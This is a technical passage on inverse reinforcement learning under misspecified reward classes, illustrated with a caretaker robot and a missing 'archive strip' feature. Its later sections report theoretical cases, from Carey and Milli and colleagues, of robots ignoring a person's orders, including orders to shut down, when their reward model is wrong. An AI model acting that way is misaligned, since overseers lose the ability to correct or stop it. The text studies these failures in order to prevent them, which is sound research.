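The natural baseline is the feature-matching bound of Abbeel and Ng. If a policy's feature totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, and the true weights have length at most 1, then the two policies' values differ by at most ε. Their algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
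3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, for any weights of length at most 1, at least one policy in the collection scores no more than ε below the demonstrator. This includes the true weights, whatever they are, so the collection contains a policy nearly as good as the demonstrator. The learner can also mix the policies at random so that the mixture nearly matches the demonstrator's totals, which removes the need to identify that policy.

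This guarantee holds even if the demonstrator isn't optimal and doesn't follow the Boltzmann model, but only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features.

The theorem also gives a sufficient number of demonstrations. For k features and a failure probability of δ, it is

m ≥ ( 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² ) · log(2k/δ).

With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations for the two features "wet" and "narrow". A designer could make every combination expressible by listing each one as a separate feature, but twelve yes/no features have 4,096 combinations, which would require 9.8 million demonstrations by the same formula. Trees and Gaussian processes exist largely to avoid needing so many demonstrations, but they do not come with this guarantee.

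Abbeel and Ng's guarantee allows for rewards outside the list of features, but the allowance can be too large to be useful. The part of the reward that the features cannot express changes a policy's value by at most its maximum magnitude divided by 1 − γ, so it changes the difference in value between two policies by at most twice that. If the archive strip carries a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.9, the allowance is 20. A robot that stood on the strip forever would lose only 10, so the guarantee permits any behaviour.

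### When the behavioural model is wrong

People do not behave exactly as the Boltzmann model or related models predict. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how far a demonstrator can depart from the learner's model before the learned reward becomes unreliable. They classified rewards only as equivalent or not, so they could not distinguish a small error from a large one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measured the distance between rewards.

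Let f be the learner's behavioural model and g the true one. Each turns a reward into a policy. The learner observes the true policy g(R\*) in full, as if it had unlimited data, and settles on some reward R with f(R) = g(R\*). Both R\* and R belong to a set of permitted rewards. Then f is *ε-robust to misspecification* with g if the following conditions hold for all rewards R₁ and R₂ in that set:

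1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. Whatever the caretaker wants, every reward that explains their behaviour under the learner's model is then close to the true one.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. The learner would therefore also succeed if its model were correct, which rules out cases where it succeeds by luck.
3. The learner's model can produce every policy that g can produce. A caretaker who never makes mistakes violates this condition if f is the Boltzmann model, which gives every action some probability.
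4. The two models differ, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

Numerical differences are a poor measure of the distance between rewards. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same tile are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour, while multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes it greatly without changing which policies are better. Skalse and Abate therefore group rewards that differ only in ways, other than scale, that leave every comparison between policies in the training environment unchanged. They choose one representative from each group, rescale the representatives to length 1, and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically, and it is never more than 1.

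#### Which mistakes are harmless

A wrong value of β changes only the scale of the reward inferred under the Boltzmann model, so the model still recovers the correct ranking. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate state that this is the only misspecification for which the Boltzmann model always does so.

A lemma in the 2023 paper explains why so little error in the learner's model of the demonstrator is tolerable. If the learner would succeed with a correct model, a mistake is harmless exactly when the demonstrator acts as the mistaken model would predict for some other reward that counts as equivalent to the true one. Most mistakes do not meet this condition.

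Even tiny errors in a learner's assumptions can matter. Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 but the caretaker's is 0.91. Adding a gain of 900 for stepping onto a tile and a loss of 1,000 on the next step doesn't change how well a reward fits the data, because the two cancel at 0.9. At 0.91 they add up to a loss of 10, which may be enough to reverse a decision. Skalse and Abate show that many models fail in this way for arbitrarily small errors in either the discount factor or the transition function.

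They also show that no continuous behavioural model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. For instance, let the detour be worth −1 and the path either −0.99 or −1.01. With β = 1, the caretaker takes the path on 50.25% of evenings if it is worth −0.99 and 49.75% if it is worth −1.01. The behaviour is almost identical, but the preferences are opposite, so the distance between the two rewards is 1. This result is less alarming than it looks, because the distance ignores the scale of the rewards, and choosing the wrong route loses only 0.01 in reward.

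#### Does the true reward have to be in the class?

The theory assumes that the states and actions are known and that the reward is a function of them. In the caretaker's building, it therefore applies to a learner that receives the tile's position, but not to one that needs to know about the sleeper. Skalse and Abate leave partially observed environments to future work.

Their appendix generalises the definition in several ways, so we should check whether any of them allows the true reward to lie outside the class.

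One generalisation gives the learner a fixed preference among rewards that fit the data, such as for short formulas or smooth functions. This preference provably never makes a non-robust model robust in the version with equivalence classes, though it can help a little in the version with distances. But the learner must still find a reward that reproduces the observed policy, and its class may contain no such reward if the true reward is outside it.

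Another approach restricts both the true and the learned reward to a smaller set, which can remove some of the failures above. For example, one source of ambiguity disappears if rewards cannot depend on the state in which an action ends. But Skalse and Abate warn that such a restriction is legitimate only if the true reward is in the smaller set. A designer who shortens the feature list to make the reward easier to identify risks excluding the true reward.

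The last one is probabilistic. If the true reward lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the model is robust on that set, then the learned reward is close to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. This comes nearest to dropping the assumption that the set contains the true reward, but it still requires a bound on the probability that it does. If there is a 30% chance that the caretaker cares about something the set omits, the learned reward is close to the true one with probability at least 70%. If the omission is certain, the bound falls to zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

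#### Treating the omission as odd behaviour

We could force omitted features into this framework by defining the "true reward" as only the part that the learner can represent, and attributing the rest of the caretaker's behaviour to an unusual behavioural model g. The definition allows this because g can be any function from rewards to policies.

For the archive strip, this fails on condition 3. The caretaker acts differently at two forks that are identical in the reward learner's input, and in the earlier example no reward computed from "wet" and "narrow" produces that difference.

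Suppose somebody is asleep on 60% of evenings. As before, the path is worth −2 when somebody is asleep and 0 otherwise, and the detour is worth −1. The caretaker takes the path 45.4% of the time, so the learner estimates its value at −1.19. The representable part of the reward excludes the sleeper, so it gives the path a value of 0. These two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, which puts them at the maximum distance of 1. But the path's true average value is −1.2, so a robot that can't detect the sleeper should take the detour. The framework would therefore assign the largest possible error to the learner's best available answer, because it measures how well the learner recovers a reward without the omitted feature, which is rarely what people want.

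### Small biases and large errors

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic about wrong behavioural models. They too found that small, carefully chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they proved that, under further assumptions, the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model, and they checked their results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

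The caretaker's choice of route illustrates both results. Suppose the learner has a sensor for the sleeper, and the path is worth −20 when somebody is asleep. A Boltzmann caretaker would then practically never take it. If the real caretaker absent-mindedly takes it once in 8,100 such evenings, the learner infers a value of −10. The same slip would make a path worth −1,000 look like −10, so the error is unbounded. For a path that the caretaker takes about two thirds of the time, a bias of one percentage point in that rate moves the inferred value by only about 0.05.

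The assumptions behind the linear bound exclude the first kind of case. According to Skalse and Abate, many of Hong and Bhatia's results require "strong log-concavity", which means roughly that the likelihood falls off quickly as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. They object that Hong and Bhatia leave open whether this normally holds, assume that a single reward fits the data best, and use plain numerical distance between rewards. These are fair criticisms of the theorem's scope, but they don't refute the practical message that better human models often give better rewards. Skalse and Abate themselves cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan that support this message.

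Hong and Bhatia's bound cannot cover omitted features. It limits the error in the reward to a constant times the error in the human model, so a perfect human model would give a perfect reward. A learner cannot infer the true reward if its class of rewards excludes it, so the bound must assume that the class contains the true reward.

A related problem arises when the learner is wrong about which options the demonstrator had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that such errors can be catastrophic. If a cart blocked the path on some evenings and the log doesn't record it, a learner may conclude that the caretaker likes detours. This is much the same mistake as with the sleeper, although here no feature is missing from the reward, because the cart isn't part of what the caretaker values.

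Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 theorem allows the true reward to lie outside the learner's reward class. It bounds the learner's error in predicting behaviour, but not how much true reward is lost because of its errors. In the sleeper example, a learner can predict the caretaker's choices as well as possible and still send the robot the wrong way.

### How much can an undetectable feature cost?

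Haug and colleagues measure that loss with the teaching risk ρ, which is the length of the part of w\* (the true weights, scaled to length 1) that the matrix A erases from the learner's input. Their theorem holds even when the input is incomplete in this way, but it assumes that the demonstrator and the learner share the same states, actions and transitions.

Suppose the first feature is 1 on dry tiles, the second is 1 on tiles that are not on the archive strip, and w\* = (0.6, 0.8). The learner receives only the first feature, so A = (1, 0). It cannot detect changes in the direction (0, 1). The weight in that direction, 0.8, is the teaching risk.

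The theorem also covers learners that match the demonstrator's visible totals only approximately. If the mismatch is less than ε, the difference in true value is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ·D.

Here D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a direction perpendicular to the erased ones. More accurate imitation shrinks the first term but not the second, which is the loss due to the omitted features.

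Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the robot can choose freely between all four kinds of tile at every step. Each total then lies between 0 and 10, so D is about 14.1, and σ(A) = 1. With ε = 0.5, the theorem limits the loss to 11.8. The caretaker stays on dry tiles off the strip and collects 14. A robot that stays on dry tiles of the strip matches the visible total exactly but collects only 6. It loses 8, which is somewhat less than the bound allows but more than half of what the caretaker collects.

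The number of inputs matters less than what they measure. If the learner's only input were the sum of the two features, the only changes it could miss would be those that raise one feature and lower the other by the same amount. The two weights nearly cancel for such changes, so the risk is 0.14, and the second term of the bound falls from 11.3 to 2.

Haug and colleagues also prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the policy that is optimal under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. On a floor with finitely many tiles, this set has corners, and the conclusion can fail. In the example above, staying on dry tiles off the strip is optimal both under the true reward and under a reward for dryness alone, even though the teaching risk is 0.8.

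#### Better demonstrations and better features

The optimal policy isn't always the best one to demonstrate, because it can mislead such a learner. In Haug and colleagues' row of five cells, where the learner recognises only the middle one, a perfect demonstrator averages a reward of 0.75 per step in the long run, but a learner that picks the mirror image averages −0.75. If the demonstrator instead gives up some reward by alternating between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, it averages 0.25, and the worst the learner can do by matching is −0.25.

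The alternative is to improve the input. Haug and colleagues let a teacher add features one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the teaching risk most. On average over 100 random grids with 70 candidate features each, this method did much better than adding features at random, and nearly as well as simulating the learner with every candidate and keeping the best.

However, the teacher needs to know w\* to calculate the teaching risk. A learner that is missing a feature can't calculate its own risk, because it doesn't know that feature's weight. The theorem bounds the loss for someone who already knows the true reward, but it does not recover the missing feature from demonstrations.

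#### What a larger class does to the risk

Haug and colleagues left nonlinear rewards to future work, but their theorem extends to them on a finite floor, because any reward on such a floor is a weighted sum of indicators, one for each situation. Their five-cell example uses such indicators. For a learner that can return any function of its input, the undetectable directions are the differences between the indicators of situations with identical inputs. Its teaching risk is the length of what remains after subtracting the true reward's average within each group of situations with identical inputs, divided by the length of the true reward.

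Take a floor with 13 tiles. One is wet and narrow, one is only wet, one is only narrow, and ten are dry and wide. One of those ten is the archive strip and another is the tile beside the wall. Count each tile twice, once for evenings with a sleeper and once for evenings without. If the caretaker has a single penalty and is otherwise indifferent, the teaching risk is as follows:

| What the caretaker avoids | Weighted sum of "wet" and "narrow" | Any function of "wet" and "narrow" | Any function of "wet", "narrow" and position |
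|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, narrow tiles | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| The archive strip | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| The tile beside the wall when somebody is asleep | 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The second column of numbers uses a larger reward class than the first, with the same input. The larger class removes the risk for the missing combination but hardly reduces it for the other two. The small reductions come from assigning part of the penalty to all dry, wide floor. Adding position to the input removes the risk for the strip, but not for the sleeper.

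A risk of 0.71 guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.9, D can be as large as 14.1, so the bound allows a loss of 10, the largest that a penalty of 1 per step could cause. The theorem is informative only when the risk is close to zero. Actual losses may be much smaller than the bound, as Haug and colleagues found in their experiments.

### When the loss has no limit

Teaching risk gives a finite bound because the feature totals are bounded and the reward is linear in them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies what can happen when these conditions don't hold. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and a machine optimises a reward that includes only some of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which indefinitely optimising any such incomplete reward leads to arbitrarily low utility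 for the person.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the building has ten hours each night to divide between deliveries and quiet, and the residents' utility is log(delivery hours) + log(quiet hours). The robot's reward mentions only deliveries:

| Delivery hours | Quiet hours | Residents' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

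The harder the robot optimises, the worse the outcome gets, without limit, because deliveries and quiet compete for the same hours and the last minutes of quiet are extremely valuable. If each hour of quiet were worth a fixed amount, the robot would still take every hour, but the loss would be limited.

This model does not include learning from demonstrations. If a caretaker schedules five hours of deliveries every night, a flexible learner has evidence that more is not better. A Gaussian process over delivery hours could learn a reward that peaks at five, which a weighted sum of delivery hours cannot. A robot with the peaked reward would stop at five hours and do much less damage. In this example, a larger class of reward functions reduces the harm from an omitted feature because the demonstrations reflect how the caretaker balanced deliveries against that feature.

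But the reward doesn't contain the reason for the balance. The robot has no preference about the other five hours, so it might spend them testing its wheels in the corridor. If the residents go on holiday and nobody needs quiet, the robot will still stop at five. The theorem describes a possible loss and the conditions for it, but doesn't help identify the missing attribute.

### Preferences averaged over hidden conditions

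The Borda count theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues describes the error most precisely. It holds even when the learned utility can be any function of the input.

Suppose somebody asks the caretaker on many evenings whether the path or the detour is better, without recording whether anyone is asleep. The path is worth −20 on the 10% of evenings when somebody is asleep and 0 on the rest, while the detour is always worth −1. A caretaker who always answers correctly prefers the path 90% of the time. A standard learner then assigns the path a value log 9 (about 2.2) higher than the detour's. But the path is worth −2 on average, which is 1 less than the detour.

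The learner has in effect weighted every evening equally, so a strong objection counts no more than a mild preference. A more flexible class of reward functions doesn't change the result, because a single number for each route already reproduces the 90% exactly.

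## Whether the learner can tell that a feature is missing

A missing feature would do less damage if the learner could detect that something was missing. A robot that detected this at the archive door could stop and wait for the caretaker. Bayesian methods return a distribution over a class of rewards, but even a wide distribution can't show that every reward in the class is wrong. The posterior probabilities add up to one over the class, so they only measure how plausible each reward is relative to the others.

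### Variance and unfamiliar inputs

Levine and colleagues suggested that a future version of GPIRL could follow a "conservative" policy, which seeks high reward but avoids states where the reward has high variance. It could also show the expert which states need more demonstrations.

Given the rewards at the inducing points, the variance of the reward at input x is

k(x, x) − k_xᵀ K⁻¹ k_x,

where k_x lists the kernel's values between x and each inducing point, and K holds its values for pairs of inducing points. The formula contains only inputs and kernel parameters, so the demonstrated actions affect it only through the choice of those parameters. It measures how far x lies from inputs the learner has already used.

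That would help a robot that had trained only in corridors one or two metres wide. In a hall ten metres wide, the variance could be close to its maximum, and a conservative robot would avoid the open floor.

The archive strip has the same input as any other dry, wide floor, so its k_x and variance are also the same. That variance is almost zero because the demonstrations cross plenty of dry, wide floor and GPIRL places an inducing point at every input they visit. The conservative policy would therefore treat the strip as some of the safest floor in the building.

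A fully Bayesian version would add uncertainty about the rewards at the inducing points, but that uncertainty shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. In the path-and-detour example, the estimate of −0.22 would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 after 1,000 evenings and 0.02 after 10,000, even though the path's true value on any given evening is either 0 or −2.

GPIRL might even miss a new feature that does appear in the input. Suppose the input has an entry for carpet, but the training building has no carpets. The entry can't help explain any choice there, so GPIRL's penalty on relevance weights pushes its weight towards zero. If the weight reaches zero, GPIRL gives carpeted floor the same low variance as bare floor. A learner that kept a distribution over relevance weights, instead of a single best value, could avoid this mistake.

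High uncertainty doesn't show that a feature is missing, either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a learner can remain unsure after observing a perfectly rational choice, even when the true goal is among its candidates. Suppose one action is best for the true goal but ties with another for best under a rival goal. If the two goals start out equally likely, seeing the person take the first action raises the probability of the true goal only to two thirds.

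### Treating a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built a cautious robot much like the one Levine and colleagues had in mind. It treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. Because the designer wrote that function for a particular training environment, it is evidence only about what mattered there.

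Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w\* the weights the designer really wants. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that a robot collects in the training environment when it optimises w̃. The model assumes that

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp( β w\*·φ̃ ),

so designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. Here β describes how good they are at it. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over w\*. Since the exact calculation is intractable, one of the approximations acts as if the robot had received β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃, and runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them.

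If the training environment has no lava, the weight on lava makes no difference to behaviour there, so its distribution stays as wide as the prior. The robot draws several sets of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and chooses the path with the highest

Σ_t min_i w_i·φ(s_t),

which scores each step by the least favourable of those weights. (The scores need a common zero point. Setting it at the average features from training worked best.)

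Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid where the robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the features included an indicator for lava, a robot that took the written reward literally could drive straight through the lava, while the cautious robot avoided it.

The harder version had no such indicator. Each terrain type produced 50 noisy numbers, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided the lava, because it plans for the worst case and some weights that fit the training map just as well give lava's numbers a very low reward. The 50 numbers distinguish lava from the other terrains, so this result is not an example of success with a missing feature.

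In another condition, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used only its output. All the methods did much worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the classifier can mistake lava for the target, and that the cautious robot's inference problem is harder because its features are no longer linear in the observations. If lava and dirt gave exactly the same input, lava would be an absent feature like the archive strip, and the robot would drive into it.

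The method also assumes that the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method would probably fail if Lavaland's input were red, green and blue colour values, because no weighted sum of those is likely to represent the true reward well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, places few restrictions on the space of true rewards but still needs a prior over that space from the start.

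### When no reward in the class fits

Another approach is to check how well the best reward explains the demonstrations. A missing feature can make a sensible demonstrator look careless. In the earlier example, two forks had identical inputs but only one led across the archive strip, and the learner's best prediction was 50% at both. The Boltzmann model makes the same prediction for someone who chooses at random (β = 0).

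*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses inefficient corrections as a sign that a robot may lack a feature, in settings where people correct the robot by pushing it. Suppose somebody pushes a robot arm away from their body, and the push happens to lower the arm. A robot that has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people would learn to stay low. But pushing sideways is an inefficient way to lower an arm, so the push is evidence that the person meant something else.

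In Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the estimate of the person's reliability is

β̂ = k / ( 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) ),

where u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the cost of effort. Take k = 7 and λ = 1. If ‖u‖² = 10 and ‖u\*‖² = 9, then β̂ = 3.5. If a push with ‖u\*‖² = 1 would have been enough, β̂ falls to about 0.4. The robot then makes a smaller update to its weights, or none.

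For full demonstrations, the robot estimates β together with the weights θ. Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1. If every θ fits best with a low β, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or plan with the posterior as usual. At β = 0 every θ predicts the same random behaviour, so the demonstration leaves the prior unchanged.

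#### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

To test the method, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypothesis class contained weighted sums of three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Could the class express it? | What the robot inferred |
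|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | A low β for all weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a high β and a wish to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

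The signal worked in the first two rows. In the third, because of the new starting position, some of the paths around the person's body also kept clear of the laptop. Distance from the laptop became a proxy for avoiding the body, and the robot assigned high confidence to the wrong explanation. When Bobu and colleagues combined all 12 demonstrations, the confidence fell, because other people had chosen their paths without regard to the laptop.

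The fourth row shows the opposite error, in which the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations look poor. The mathematically best path lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually.

Another 12 people each made single corrections to the arm. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). In a final study with 12 participants, the robot learned from corrections as it moved. Estimating β instead of fixing it significantly reduced the robot's error when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001), but the two methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature.

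Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning something wrong but still doesn't learn what the person meant to teach it.

The test also needed labeled corrections. Bobu and colleagues decided which values of β̂ counted as low by using corrections whose purpose they knew, because they had told people what to correct. A robot in somebody's home wouldn't have such labels for features that its designers never thought of.

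### Mistakes and preferences

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't distinguish a wrong reward class from a wrong behavioural model. The people who lowered the cup gradually may have been bad at minimising its distance from the table, or they may also have wanted a smooth movement.

Armstrong and Mindermann state a more general limit in the title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler explanations, may not separate preferences from mistakes. Suppose the caretaker usually takes the detour. One explanation is that the detour has a higher reward and the caretaker tends to choose the better option. Another is that the path has a higher reward and the caretaker tends to choose the worse option. The second explanation reverses the sign of both the reward and β in the Boltzmann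 formula, which leaves exp(β × reward) unchanged. It therefore predicts exactly the same choices and is hardly more complicated.

We reject the second explanation because of knowledge about people that doesn't come from the caretaker's choices. The learner also can't tell from those choices alone whether a detour it can't explain was a slip or a response to something missing from the input. If it was a slip, the robot should ignore it, but if the caretaker was avoiding a sleeper, the robot should take the detour too.

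### Missing and superfluous features

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that decides whether to follow orders from a person who knows the true reward weights but sometimes gives a bad order. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the best action under that estimate. If its model is right and it uses its posterior mean, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes.

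They then gave simulated robots the wrong list of features. In each round the robot chose between ten actions, and it used the weights that made the orders most likely. The two kinds of mistake had very different effects:

- With superfluous features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the right list. It still did better than a blindly obedient robot, and with enough orders it reached the best possible performance.
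- With missing features, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot.

Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is far better than including too few. That is good advice for this set-up, where features are independent random numbers and there are many orders to learn from. It is less safe when inputs are correlated, as Tien and colleagues found with simulated robots.

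One of their examples helps explain the disobedience. Three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both others. If the person orders it for a reason the features don't capture, the robot can only treat the order as a mistake.

This suggests a test for missing features. For the first few rounds, the robot obeys every order. After each one, it fits feature weights to that order alone and checks whether the order is the best action under those weights. With the right features, it nearly always should be. If the check fails too often, the robot treats its feature list as incomplete and keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't.

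### What a larger class does to these tests

All the misfit tests depend on the class failing to explain something. A larger class can explain more, so it gives fewer warnings.

Milli and colleagues' test can fail to detect a missing feature when the robot has only nine others. If the robot has one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so two of the ten possible orders pass. If it has nine features with random values, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights. Every order then passes, even if the person also cares about a tenth feature that the robot lacks.

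Bobu and colleagues call the difficulty of detecting a missing feature perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. With a more expressive class of reward functions, some reward may always explain a demonstration, so the robot mistakes a missing feature for a little noise. They argue that only more, and more varied, data can help.

Suppose a designer notices that the caretaker looks unreliable near the archive strip and extends the input to fix the problem. As in the earlier example, the archive has the only red doormat in the training building.

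| What the reward can depend on | Does the caretaker still look unreliable? | Is the reward right in a new building? |
|---|---|---|
| "Wet" and "narrow" | Yes | No |
| Also the colour of the nearest doormat | No | Only if red mats mark the archive there too |
| Also the tile's position | No | No |
| Also the distance from the archive door | No | Yes |
| A separate value for every tile and action | No | No |

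Four of the five versions remove the warning, but only one of those four is right in every building. The last version would remove it for almost any demonstrator, because it can reproduce their choices whatever their reasons.

Even with a small class of reward functions, the learner may get no sign that the sleeper is missing from its input, because a single value for the path already matches the caretaker's average behaviour. Only repeated choices on the same evening can reveal the misfit. If the sleeper stays all evening and the robot passes the wall twice, the two choices have a correlation of about 0.09, while a model with one fixed reward predicts none. A correlation of that size would reach twice its standard error after about 500 evenings, and the test could then show that something is missing but not what it is.

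### Deferring to people under a wrong class

A robot that can't detect that its reward class is wrong may still let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a reason to expect this. A robot that is uncertain about what a fairly rational person wants has an incentive to let that person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence about the reward.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that this incentive can disappear when the robot's model of the reward is wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. In Carey's first example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 if a hidden number θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which it is.

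In 10% of cases a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot computes 54 instead of −50. The risky action then looks better for every θ, so the robot takes it regardless of the person's orders. The robot is faulty and θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contributes an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average under any strategy. An off switch that the robot can choose to ignore doesn't help.

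The faulty robot may be completely unsure about θ, but its uncertainty gives it no reason to defer, because under its wrong model no possible answer would change its decision.

The error in Carey's examples is a wrong sign, but a missing feature could have the same effect. Suppose the caretaker shouts "stop" as the robot reaches the archive strip. Every reward function the robot can consider gives the strip the same value as other dry, wide floor, and long experience has made the robot certain that such floor is harmless. Under its model, the most likely explanation is that the caretaker has made a mistake. Carey's examples are small games with losses chosen to produce the failure, so they show that it is possible but not how often it would happen.

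Earlier theorems about deference don't rule this out. For example, the theorem of Milli and colleagues assumes that the robot has the correct posterior over the person's reward. Carey notes that a wrong reward function or a wrong prior breaks this assumption, and that more evidence won't necessarily correct the posterior.

Milli and colleagues proposed having the robot test its model first and obey the person if the test fails. Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot's model merges two actions, one good and one bad, into a single action. The person always orders the good action. The robot records this as the merged action, which is what it predicted, so its model passes the test. The robot then carries out the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never obey the order to shut down. This is the same problem as the tiles with identical inputs, except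 that here the robot can't distinguish two actions.

Another reply is to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey considers this unrealistic because exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers would have to approximate it without making a serious mistake.

Carey also considers building in the shutdown command so that the robot can't ignore it. In the example, this restores a positive average of 0.9, since the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. But the loss returns if a faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work. If the robot is rewarded for shutting down, a large enough reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down when it should be working.

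Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, and a robot with no incentive to disable or avoid it. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't construct it. Milli and colleagues would object to a robot that always obeys, because it couldn't correct a person's mistakes, but they too recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. A shutdown module relies on a person to notice the error in time, so the robot doesn't have to detect that a feature is missing.

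## Recovering a missing feature with information from outside the demonstrations

A person who stops the robot at the archive door could also explain what it did wrong. For the archive strip, it is enough to define the missing feature, for example as "distance from the archive door", because the robot can compute that from records it already has. If the feature depends on something the records don't contain, such as whether somebody is asleep behind the wall tonight, the person has to supply a measurement.

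Singliar and Margineantu (2012), in *Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Instructed Feature Construction*, proposed having a domain expert supply the features. An expert can describe a feature in one sentence, such as "keep clear of the archive door", but somebody still has to turn that sentence into a function of the recorded state. This is harder for a feature such as "not too close to my face", so later methods let people teach a feature by example.

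### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, introduced a method known as FERL. Their example is a robot arm that carries a mug over somebody's laptop because it has no feature for laptops. FERL proceeds as follows:

1. The person pushes the arm aside. The robot estimates how well its present features explain the push, using the reliability estimate β̂ from the previous section.
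2. If β̂ is below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments), the robot pauses and asks for *feature traces*. The person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions.
3. A neural network learns a function φ(s) of the state that falls along every trace.
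4. The robot adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero.
5. The robot goes back to the original push, uses it to update the weights, and plans a new path.

In step 3, the network learns from pairs of states. If s comes before s′ in a trace, then φ(s) should be higher than φ(s′), and training raises the probability

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / ( exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)) ).

The method also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one, so this probability should be one half for two starts or two ends. People can enter a percentage for a trace that starts or ends partway. Ten traces of 31 states each give 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of starts or ends.

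A trace shows how the feature varies but not whether the person likes it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) accordingly classes feature traces as purely supplementary, since they need another type of feedback before they can affect a reward. In FERL, the original push provides it. If the weights are costs and Φ is the total of the new feature along a path, the update is

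new weight = old weight − α( Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path) ),

where α is the step size. If the planned path had a total "nearness to the laptop" of 4 and the push lowered it to 1, the weight rises from 0 to 3α. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, which after the lesson is normally the new one.

The caretaker could teach the archive strip this way by driving the robot a few times from the strip to an acceptable distance away. The network would need the robot's position as input, but nobody would have to write a formula.

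### What the feature network receives

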